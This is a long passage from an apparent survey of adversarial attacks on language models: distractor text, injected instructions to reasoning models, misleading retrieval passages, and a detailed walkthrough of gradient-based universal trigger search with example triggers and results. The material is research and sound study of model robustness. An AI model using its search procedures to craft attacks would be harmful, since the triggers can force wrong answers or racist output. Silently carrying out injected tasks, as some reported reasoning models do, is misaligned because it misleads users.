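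*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports an even stronger effect, but its test is not a fair one here. The model had to find a numeric code in a long text. Distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%. One decoy that repeated the real sentence with a different number cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two thirds. These decoys are not compatible additions, because a careful person could not tell which number was right either.

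Unrelated text can lower a model's score for the correct answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how a short sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changed the model's raw score for "Berlin". "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer is wanted. The unrelated sentence "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1.

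They traced part of this loss to a small number of attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention to it and took less from the question. Their support for "Berlin" weakened mainly because they contributed less from the question, and to a lesser extent because the added words worked against it. Blocking about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. This fix requires knowing which tokens were added. The circuit analysis also used older models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

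### When the added text gives an order

A distractor sentence misleads a model by what it states. Added text can also tell the model to do something, which is called prompt injection when the instruction comes from material the model should only read. Both can produce the same wrong answer, but they exploit different weaknesses, so a model that resists distractors may still follow injected instructions.

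In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated task into the user's prompt, along with an instruction that conflicted with the original task, such as one to favour a particular answer. The inserted tasks were competition mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple arithmetic. The team tested the attack on six reasoning models across five benchmarks.

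Accuracy fell most when the added task came at the end of the prompt, by 60.4% on average, compared with 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. Zhang and colleagues describe the damage as "up to 60%", but that figure is an average, and some models lost more. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.2% to below 1% on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust of the six, fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, depending on the task. Hard mathematics problems were not reliably more distracting than simple sums.

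Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary injections that contained no task to solve, which helps to separate the effect of distraction from that of obedience to the injection. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 scored below 1% with the ordinary injections alone, so adding a task could hardly lower its score further. In a test of following detailed instructions, it scored 88.0% normally, 47.7% with an ordinary injection and 8.1% with a programming task. In a test of using software tools, the corresponding scores were 49.8%, 46.2% and 9.2%. The added task clearly contributed to the drop in these two tests, but the overall averages combine distraction and obedience, so they should not be read as the effect of irrelevant text alone.

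A user who sees only the final answer would often not know that the model had been distracted. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model carried out the added task in its reasoning but did not mention it in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, makes the model easier to distract. But in their printed table, the version with this training scores higher under all five distractors on both benchmarks, and lower without them. The column labels may be swapped, but as printed the table suggests the opposite of the claim.

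*Lost in the Noise* mixes statements and instructions to a lesser degree. Its random documents contain no instructions to the model, but its random chats include other users' requests, which a model might try to answer. This could help explain why four of the seven models scored lower with a random chat than with a random document. GSM-DC adds only statements, so its results cannot come from a model following an inserted instruction.

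### Passages from a search

Retrieval systems encounter distractors even without an attacker, because searches often return passages that are close to what was asked for but not quite right. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that are true but concern the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, while the passage gives the 2016 figure. Jia and Liang's sentence about Tadakatsu has the same kind of mismatch, but here the facts are real.

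Wang and colleagues wrote 959 multiple-choice questions with an option for "insufficient information", and prepared three short passages for each. One gave the correct answer, one stated a true fact about a different year, place or person, and one falsely assigned that fact to the case in the question. The last two supported the same wrong option. The researchers tested six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with different combinations of these passages. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step thinking mode in those that had one.

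The results cover questions that each model had answered correctly with no passage at all. The rates below are averages over the six models.

| Passages in the prompt | Switched to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| True fact about another case | 29.3% |
| False statement about the case in question | 75.4% |
| Correct passage and true fact about another case | 0.9% |
| Correct passage and false statement | 21.0% |

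True but inapplicable facts did almost no harm when the correct passage was present. This is a considerable obstacle for an attacker who can only add text and so cannot remove that passage. The 2017 models did far worse when Jia and Liang added a single sentence, but the comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues used passages of one claim each, with the year or place spelled out, and did not search for the most damaging passages. False statements remained effective, but they are not compatible additions because they contradict the correct passage.

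Position mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where an inserted instruction had the most effect at the end of the prompt. Models chose the wrong option 38.1% of the time when the false statement came before the correct passage, and 3.9% of the time when it came after. The kind of text may not fully explain the difference between the studies, because their models and tasks also differed, but the results don't support a general rule that the last text has the most influence.

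The models erred partly because they did not notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly, on a sample of 200 questions, whether the passage about another case applied, they correctly said no only 62.4% of the time. Even when a model had correctly judged a passage inapplicable, it chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time when answering the question itself. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors from these passages, but mostly because they declined to answer more often. The instruction also made them less accurate when the correct passage was present.

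Better search does not remove the problem and may add to it. *The Distracting Effect* scores an irrelevant passage p for a question q as

DE = 1 − P(no answer | q, p).

P is the probability that the model declines to answer, as its prompt instructs it to do when the passage does not contain the answer. A score near 1 means that the model almost always answers when given the passage. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had higher scores than those further down, and using a second program to re-sort the results, with the best ones first, raised the scores at the top further. An irrelevant passage that the search mistakes for a relevant one is thus also more likely to mislead the model. Fine-tuning on highly distracting passages is one possible remedy.

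### Results from newer models

Akimitsu's study from August 2026 covers the widest range of models. It uses 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each in two versions, one with an added irrelevant passage, typically of 37 words. The passage looks relevant but doesn't change the answer or the method. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without one, producing more than 45,000 scored responses.

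The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Thirty-seven of the models did worse with it, one by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error. Asking a model to explain its answer raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss from the passage.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between these losses, 11 and 14 points, is not statistically reliable. But as a share of what they originally got right, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others 31%, so the conclusion depends partly on which measure is used. Only five models had no reasoning mode. The study does establish that reasoning by default did not come close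 to removing the problem.

With the extra passage, the models used about the same number of tokens and answered about 12% faster, whereas in *Lost in the Noise* the most similar distractors lengthened the reasoning. The two studies used different models and material, and they also made different comparisons. Akimitsu compared problems with and without a distractor, while Lee and colleagues compared distractors of different similarity. Longer reasoning is therefore not a dependable sign that a prompt contains a distractor. Responses in Akimitsu's study also looked about as coherent with the passage, with the final answer following from the written reasoning 84.6% of the time, compared with 85.9% without it.

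Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers cannot train on them. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether the passages might mislead a careful economist, and the study, unlike Jia and Liang's, has no human comparison.

Some small open-weight models can handle a lot of irrelevant text when the task is simple enough. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a chain of four deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most remained stable with 32 of these rules, and some, including phi-4-reasoning-plus, qwen3.5-9b and gpt-oss:20b, still answered everything correctly with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Neither size nor reasoning training predicted which models would remain accurate.

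Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested eight models from four families on longer tasks, using disturbed versions of scientific problems that the models solved over 3 to 13 turns. Models with higher accuracy on the undisturbed problems sometimes lost more accuracy, and an error could stay hidden for several turns before it affected the result. However, the 13 kinds of disturbance include removing conditions and altering data, which an attacker who can only add text cannot do, so the study does not isolate the effect of distractors.

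The evidence on added text alone comes mostly from models that have since been replaced. GSM-DC, *Lost in the Noise* and the distractor-injection study all tested models from 2025 or earlier. *MisleadQA*, from October 2026, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to help prepare and check the questions, and tested smaller, older models.

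## How universal triggers are found by gradient search

Most of the distractors described so far fit only one question or problem. A universal trigger works on many inputs, so the attacker needs to search only once. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) showed how to find such triggers with a model's gradients. They tested the triggers on classification, reading comprehension and text generation.

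### One addition for a whole dataset

The attacker first chooses the wrong output that the trigger should cause, known as the target prediction. For positive film reviews, the target is the label "negative". If ỹ stands for the target, the attacker looks for the trigger α that achieves

min over α of E[ L(θ, α + x, ỹ) ].

L now measures the error against the target instead of the correct label, so a low loss means the attack is working. The expression α + x is the input with the trigger in front.

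An attack on a single text x minimises the same loss, L(θ, α + x, ỹ), without averaging over other texts. The added text α can then exploit anything peculiar to x, such as a lukewarm phrase in a good review, but the attacker must see x beforehand and run a new search for each text. Once someone has found a universal trigger, people with no access to the model can use it too, even on texts written after the search.

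### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on words

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can calculate its gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly calculates the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction. This works for images because a slightly changed pixel value is still a pixel value. But a small step away from the embedding of "the" almost certainly leads to a point that is not the embedding of any word, so the attacker cannot type it. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) warn in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that descent in this space can end far from any valid text.

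Trying every possible trigger is not feasible, since even three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. Jia and Liang's AddAny search avoided this problem only by leaving out most of the vocabulary.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate in *HotFlip*, mainly to change single characters. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's label for an article about the township of Soweto from world news to science and technology, which it predicted with 95% confidence.

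Suppose that the current trigger word has the embedding e, and that g is the gradient of the loss at that point. If the attacker replaces the word with one whose embedding is e′, the loss changes by approximately

(e′ − e) · g,

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope and assumes that it stays equally steep all the way from e to e′. The attacker wants a low loss for the target, so the word with the lowest score looks best.

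Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the current word lie at (0, 0), and let the gradient be (1, −2). The attacker considers three replacements:

| Candidate embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −1 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (−1) × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) | −2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) | 2 |

The search picks the word at (−1, 0.5), which is estimated to lower the loss by 2. The word at (2, 0) would make the attack worse.

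For a universal trigger, g is the average gradient over a batch of inputs. Averaging the gradients first gives the same result as scoring a word on each input and averaging the scores, but takes much less computation. The word with the best average score may not be the best for every input. For example, the gradient (1, −2) could be the average of (3, −2) from review A and (−1, −2) from review B. The word at (−1, 0.5) then scores −4 on review A and 0 on review B, while the word at (1, 1) scores 1 on review A and −3 on review B. An attacker interested only in review B would choose (1, 1), but the universal search selects (−1, 0.5) because its average score is better.

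The estimate saves a lot of computing. To measure the exact loss for each of 50,000 words in one position on 100 reviews, the attacker would have to run the model 5 million times. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward run for each review, and scoring the words then takes 50,000 short calculations.

HotFlip is less convenient for insertions than for swaps. An insertion shifts every later character, so Ebrahimi and colleagues had to score each one as a chain of swaps. The trigger search avoids this by putting placeholder words in front of the text from the start and swapping only those, but the attacker must fix the trigger's length in advance.

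### Why the attacker still checks the true loss

The score is only an estimate, since the slope may flatten or reverse between the old word and the new one. In the example, the word at (−1, 0.5) was predicted to lower the loss by 2. When the attacker runs the model with that word in place, the loss might instead rise by 0.3, while the word at (1, 1) lowers it by 0.8. The attacker would then choose the word at (1, 1).

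Su and colleagues measured how often such errors occur when an attacker builds a passage that a search system will rank highly for many queries. The gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time, but placed it among the top ten 58% of the time. The percentages may differ for other tasks, but they show why an attacker would use the scores to shortlist words and then test each one. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors to words far from the current one, since a first-order approximation is most accurate close to its starting point. Their own search for tokens that make language models malfunction considers only the 32 nearest neighbours at each step.

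With this check included, Wallace and colleagues' search runs as follows:

1. Put a placeholder trigger, such as "the the the", in front of every input in a batch.
2. Run the model and average the gradient of the loss for the trigger words over the batch.
3. For the first position in the trigger, score every word in the vocabulary and keep the *k* best.
4. Put each of these words into the trigger, measure the true loss on the batch, and keep the *b* triggers with the lowest loss.
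5. Move to the next position, extend each of the surviving triggers with *k* candidates, and again keep the best *b*.
6. After the last position, repeat the process with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Keeping several partial solutions is called beam search, and *b* is the beam size. It allows the search to keep a word that looks slightly worse at first but combines well with a later word. Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates for both film reviews and reading comprehension. For film reviews they used a beam size of 1, which keeps only the best trigger at each step. For reading comprehension they used a beam size of 5, so the search tests up to 100 triggers at each position. The wider beam improved results substantially for reading comprehension but little or not at all for classification. Testing more candidates helped greatly in an experiment on film reviews.

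They also ran the search from several starting points and reached similar losses each time, so they conclude that a model has many effective triggers. Blocking one known trigger would therefore achieve little.

Some models need small changes to the method. ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from its context, has no fixed list of word embeddings to score, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters instead. Models that split words into parts can split the text differently after a token is replaced, so the program converts the trigger back into text and splits it again after each replacement. This rarely caused trouble with triggers of three to six tokens.

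### What the triggers did to the models of 2019

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search so that the trigger could not be an insult. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this phrase to the start of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase expresses no opinion of the film, so the correct label stays the same.

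Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, with diminishing returns. A one-word trigger lowered it by about 40 percentage points, to about 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to about 13%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had already applied their score to reviews from the same collection, but they allowed only one or two swaps per review, between words with very similar meanings. They fooled their classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. The two classifiers differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the changes each attack allowed, because an attacker who adds words can choose almost any word in the vocabulary.

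Wallace and colleagues tested triggers for natural language inference on SNLI, a large collection of premise and hypothesis pairs from Stanford, by adding a single word to the front of each hypothesis. With "nobody" added, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions, compared with 1.96% before. With "sad", it labelled 94.19% of them neutral. The triggers had much less effect on contradiction examples, where the most effective of five reported words, "impress", reduced accuracy from 84.80% to 63.79%.

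Some of these new answers may be right. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language (2025)* argues that triggers in this task also change the meaning of the example, so the new answer is still correct. If the hypothesis is that a man is playing a guitar, putting "nobody" in front of it nearly negates it. Putting "sad" in front arguably makes neutral the right answer, because the premise will rarely reveal the man's mood. Many of these additions are therefore doubtful by the standard of compatibility, and the figures overstate the model's mistakes by an unknown amount. The thesis proposes adding a second goal to the search that favours triggers that preserve the meaning.

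In reading comprehension, the model can only choose words that appear in the text, so the trigger has to include the false answer. Wallace and colleagues chose one false answer for each type of question and searched for the words around it, usually four before and four after. For "where" questions the answer was "new york", and the search produced the trigger ";: ' where new york may area where they". They put the trigger at the start of every SQuAD paragraph with a question of that type and counted the attack as successful only if the model gave exactly the chosen answer. The model was a version of BiDAF, one of the systems that Jia and Liang had used to develop AddSent.

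| Question type | Full trigger | Same trigger with another false answer | False answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| Where | 46.7% | 49.2% | 16.9% |
| When | 44.0% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Why | 31.6% | 44.5% | 0.6% |

The last column shows that the words around the answer matter a good deal, particularly for "why" questions. The attacker can also replace the false answer without searching again. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles", the trigger worked slightly better, although they had not optimised it for that answer.

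Their abstract gives a higher figure of 72% for "why" questions. They got that result on a different model, after removing words from the trigger to find the version that worked best on that model. The 31.6% in the table is for the model on which they ran the search.

AddSent reduced BiDAF's performance more than these triggers did, but it builds a sentence to match each question. The triggers depend only on the question's first word, and they are designed to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing a mistake of any kind.

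The last experiment used GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. A generator has no label to change, so Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would lead it to write racist text. They found a nonsensical sequence of six tokens. Given only this sequence, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. One of the tokens was a word for a racial group, but that word alone produced such statements in only 2 of 100 samples. The trigger also worked on a version with 345 million parameters, which produced racist statements in 58 samples. Wallace and colleagues labelled the samples themselves and acknowledge that such judgements are highly subjective.

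### Taking a step and finding the nearest word

Ordinary gradient descent can still play a part if the attacker returns to a real word after every step. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, developed this method at about the same time. They start with random words. For each word in the trigger, they move its embedding along the gradient to the point

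z = e + η g,

where η is the size of the step. They then replace the word with the one whose embedding has the most similar direction to z. This is a projected-gradient method, because it projects an impossible point back onto the nearest permitted one. A positive η raises the loss for the correct label, so that any wrong label counts as a success. A negative η lowers the loss for a chosen target instead.

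Unlike HotFlip's scores, this method depends on a suitable step size, as the earlier example shows. The attacker wants a lower loss, so a step of size 0.1 against the gradient (1, −2) leads from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0.2). The nearest word by ordinary distance is still the one at (0, 0), so nothing changes. A step of size 0.5 leads to (−0.5, 1), where the nearest word is the one at (−1, 0.5), which HotFlip's score also selects. The method also considers only one replacement at a time and accepts it without checking whether the loss has improved.

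Behjati and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers that sort news articles into four categories. Their standard model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. Adding one word, "abandonware", reduced its accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%. Two words reduced it to 30.05%, and three to 25.35%. The four categories were equally common in the test, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 25%. With the triggers added, the LSTM assigned most articles to science and technology. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the damage came from the choice of words.

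How much a single trigger word lowers accuracy depends heavily on the network and the word's position, but a longer trigger can make up for a more resistant network or a poor position. One word at the start left two other versions of the network with accuracies of 87.92% and 89.07%, but three words reduced both to below 29%. On the standard LSTM, one word left accuracy at 88.72% when placed at the end of the article and at about 92% when placed in the middle. Ten words reduced it to about 25% at the start, middle and end.

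Wallace and colleagues tried a similar projection and found that it converged more slowly than the first-order scores, so they used the scores in all their experiments. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with three-word triggers on film reviews. They also tested random words, keeping the ones with the best true loss. The table shows how many reviews the classifier still labelled correctly.

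| Search method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| First-order scores | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Step to the nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random words, chosen by true loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |

The random search did nearly as well as the gradient on positive reviews, and better than the projection on both kinds of review. Much of the success of these attacks seems to come from checking the true loss, at least when good triggers are common. They were common here because Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, so the 8.6% is not comparable with Wallace and colleagues' 29.1%. Writing "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews was enough to reduce accuracy to 37.8%, and a human reader might also hesitate over a review that began that way.

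### What later searches changed

A phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot, so several researchers have looked for triggers that read more naturally. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, combined a gradient search with a program that generates English phrases. The resulting triggers were harder to identify than earlier ones, both in automatic tests and for human readers.

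Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the first-order scores but accepted only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also penalised phrases that had low probability under a language model. The resulting triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", cut accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. But a fluent phrase is more likely to mean something, and this one plainly expresses an opinion. An attacker who wants a natural trigger has to make sure it doesn't also give readers a good reason to change the label.

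Su and colleagues made the search more efficient. The version of HotFlip they started from picks a random position and tests the 150 most promising words for it. If none helps, the search may return to the same position and test the same words again. Their version tests the five most promising words at each of 30 positions, which takes the same number of runs, and moves on to lower-ranked words only when none of these helps. On one search system, this raised the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

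The first-order score is still used. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents that an attacker plants in a retrieval system, and calculates the exact loss only for a shortlist of fluent candidates. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to alter a model's written reasoning so that other people's models learn less when trained on it. Later attacks on models with safety training use related searches.

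An attacker does not always need gradients. In *FlipJev* (2026), a search with only query access to the model found shared suffixes that changed the model's decision on 43% of documents not used in the search.

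## Why universal triggers work and how far they transfer

A phrase that works on thousands of unrelated inputs cannot depend on the details of any one of them, so it presumably exploits a general pattern in how the model handles the task. Wallace and colleagues therefore used their triggers to study what models had learned. They found a fairly simple explanation of why the triggers work for natural language inference, and a less complete one for reading comprehension.

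### Words that give away the label

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. People who do this many times tend to reuse the same devices. For example, they can contradict a description of people in a park by writing that nobody is there or that everyone is sleeping. Earlier research had found artefacts in SNLI, which are accidental patterns linking words in the hypothesis to labels. A model can learn these patterns and score well without properly comparing the two sentences.

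Wallace and colleagues measured the link between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the label together. The denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated, so a PMI of zero means no association. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and a word appears in 1,200 hypotheses, of which 1,000 are contradictions. With no association, only 400 of them would be contradictions. The PMI is therefore the natural logarithm of 1,000/400 = 2.5, which is about 0.92.

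A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, would have a higher PMI of log 3, or about 1.10, even though a single case is very weak evidence. Adding 100 to every count corrects for this. If the common word's other 200 hypotheses are split evenly between neutral and entailment, its counts become 1,100, 200 and 200, and its PMI falls only to about 0.79. The rare word's counts become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls almost to zero.

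Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word for contradiction, and all ten triggers listed for that label, including "sleeping", "cats" and "zombies", were in the top 3%. Eight of the ten triggers for the neutral label were in its top 2%.

They also chose words by PMI alone, without any gradient search. They took three of the words most associated with contradiction and put each in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises. One model's accuracy on these examples fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv". The first two words arguably change what the hypothesis claims, but "tv", which lowered accuracy the most, has no clear meaning in front of an unrelated sentence.

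This test would be stronger with a control, because entailment examples are very easy to attack. Song and colleagues generated 256 random three-word sequences and kept the most damaging one, which reduced another SNLI model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.76% to 0.36%. The best random sequence was less effective on neutral examples, where accuracy fell to 17.43%, and on contradictions, where it fell to 61.48%. Artefacts explain well which words the gradient search selects, but an attacker can break entailment without knowing about them.

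### Why triggers rarely force "entailment"

Single-word triggers lowered accuracy on contradiction examples by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The resulting errors were mostly neutral answers. In one model, the triggers reduced wrong "entailment" answers from 5.10% of contradictions to between 0.03% and 2.87%, depending on which of the five most effective words was used.

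Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise. A fixed phrase cannot create this overlap with a premise the attacker has not seen, and most of the words it adds will appear only in the hypothesis, which lowers the overlap. An attacker could copy words from each premise, but the addition would then differ for every input and no longer be universal. Naik and colleagues' stress tests fit this explanation, since adding a tautology to the hypothesis also led models to answer "neutral" too often.

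The search for triggers that force entailment also relied less on artefacts. Only five of the ten words it found were among the 5% most associated with entailment, and one of the ten, "conspicuous", ranked below more than three quarters of the vocabulary.

Longer triggers can still greatly reduce accuracy on contradiction examples. When Song and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' method to search for a five-word trigger, they found "mammals tall beings interact near", which lowered accuracy on these examples from 79.83% to 13.44%. These general words could describe many scenes, so they might well suggest entailment. But the reported figure covers only accuracy, and the wrong answers may have been mostly neutral.

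### Matching the type of answer

In SQuAD, the model picks its answer from the paragraph, so there are no fixed labels for words to be associated with. Wallace and colleagues therefore used PMI to measure which words tend to appear within four tokens of the correct answer to each type of question. "Because" had the highest PMI of any word before answers to "why" questions, and the trigger for those questions includes it. But that trigger also includes "how", which never appears just before those answers, and the trigger for "when" questions includes "evergreen", which never appears just after a correct answer.

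They then built triggers from associated words alone. For each type of question, they drew words at random from the ten with the highest PMI, placed them around the false answer, and kept the best of 20 attempts. On BiDAF, these triggers succeeded on 25.5% of "who" questions, 29.1% of "when" questions, 19.9% of "where" questions and no "why" questions. Except on "who" questions, adding the false answer by itself worked about as well. Word association therefore explains much less here than in SNLI.

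Shortening the questions gave a better clue to why the triggers work. Other researchers had found that SQuAD models often give the same answer when they see only the question word, such as "when?" instead of "when was the battle?". The triggers succeeded less than half the time with full questions, but with only the question word they succeeded on all the "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96.0% of the "why" questions.

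Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model strongly favours the trigger's false answer because it seems to fit the type of question. This also explains why an attacker can replace "new york" with "los angeles" and get similar results. But the shortened questions exaggerate the effect, because "who?" alone has no identifiable correct answer and the model can use only the question type. The lower success rates on full questions show that the other words often lead the model back to the right answer.

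The words around the false answer must still contribute to the attack, since the answer alone works less well. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the order of these words matters by shuffling them ten times, and whether the trigger's position matters by moving it from the start of the paragraph to the end. They used triggers developed on two versions of BiDAF at once. The table shows how often BiDAF gave the false answer.

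| Question type | Original trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

For three of the four types, at least one other word order worked nearly as well as the original. The exception is the "why" trigger, which depends heavily on word order but works slightly better at the end of the paragraph. A defender who checks only the beginning of a text would therefore miss some effective triggers.

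Removing any single word made the triggers less effective on BiDAF. On a different model, which used ELMo embeddings, removing certain words raised the success rate from 31.4% to 42.8% for "when" questions and from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions. The search had apparently added words that helped only against BiDAF. An attacker has to query the second model to find out which words to remove, so only the lower rates measure transfer without access to that model.

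### What fluency costs

If triggers worked only as strings of odd words, a simple filter could catch them. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the film review data, compared with about 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. Song and colleagues tried to make triggers less obvious by searching for phrases instead of separate words.

They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into an English phrase. Their program adds the phrase to a batch of reviews, measures the classifier's loss, and uses the gradient to adjust the random numbers instead of the words. It keeps the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces nonsense if they move too far. After 256 searches from different starting points, it picks the phrase with the lowest value of

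m₁ + 0.05 · m₂,

where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy with the phrase added and m₂ is the phrase's average loss under GPT-2, which is lower for more natural text.

The table compares these phrases with triggers from Wallace and colleagues' search. Neither search could use words from a list of sentiment terms. Without a trigger, the classifier correctly labelled 89.00% of positive reviews and 82.57% of negative reviews.

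| Trigger length | Positive reviews, fluent | Positive reviews, word search | Negative reviews, fluent | Negative reviews, word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 43.01% | 18.92% | 19.96% | 9.10% |
| 5 words | 25.85% | 10.67% | 17.11% | 5.26% |
| 8 words | 26.95% | 15.51% | 8.55% | 2.85% |

Fluent phrases made weaker attacks at every length, but an attacker could partly compensate by using a longer phrase. The three-word phrase for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency". On positive reviews, the three-word phrase reduced accuracy only slightly more than the best of 256 random word sequences, which reduced it to 49.17%.

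Song and colleagues say that there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and strength, and they found almost no correlation between the two (−0.08) among the 256 candidates for one attack. But all of those candidates came from the phrase generator, so the correlation doesn't measure how much strength the attacker loses by using the generator. The table suggests that this loss is considerable. Choosing the more natural candidates weakened the attack very little by comparison. When Song and colleagues ignored naturalness at this stage, accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 8.55% to 7.68%.

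The phrases were more natural than the word lists, but less natural than unaltered text. In a direct comparison, 77.78% of human ratings favoured the fluent trigger. When people judged single texts, they called 44.27% of those with fluent triggers natural, compared with 22.84% for the older triggers and 83.11% for unaltered text. The eight-word phrase for positive reviews, for example, was still unnatural: "the accident forced the empty windows shut down".

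That phrase also has gloomy associations, even though it contains no banned words. The classifier may have learned that reviews mentioning accidents and emptiness tend to be negative, which would be an artefact much like those in SNLI. Arockiaraj and colleagues, who allowed openly emotional words, found that making triggers more fluent did not consistently weaken them. Their more grammatical triggers were stronger than those from the ordinary search on positive reviews but slightly weaker on negative ones, where they left accuracy at 12.1%.

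In natural language inference, a fluent trigger can change the correct answer, just as "nobody" can. Song and colleagues reduced accuracy on entailment examples to 0.06% by putting "he was jailed" in front of the hypothesis, but a premise would almost never support that claim, so "entailment" would usually no longer be the correct label.

### From one model to another

A universal trigger works on most inputs of a task, but it may still fail on other models. People sometimes call a trigger universal when they mean that it transfers to other models.

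In early experiments, triggers mostly transferred well between models. Wallace and colleagues used two models to search for SNLI triggers, then tested the triggers on a third, whose accuracy on entailment examples fell by 90.25 percentage points on average. The two models used in the search lost 88.69 and 88.96 points. The artefact account predicts this transfer, because all three models had learned from the same hypotheses.

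Transfer was less reliable in reading comprehension. The trigger for "where" questions worked on 46.7% of examples with BiDAF, but on less than 10% with each of three other models. Some of the apparent transfer came from the false answer alone. The trigger for "when" questions succeeded 20.8% of the time on the QANet model, but adding the false answer without the surrounding words succeeded 19.2% of the time. Transfer was clearer for the "why" trigger, which succeeded 49.7% of the time on the ELMo model, compared with 12.9% for the false answer alone.

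Searching for triggers on two versions of BiDAF together often helped them transfer, probably because the triggers then depended less on the peculiarities of one network. For "who" questions, the joint search lowered the success rate on BiDAF itself from 48.3% to 34.4%, but raised it from 15.4% to 33.5% on a version that reads words letter by letter.

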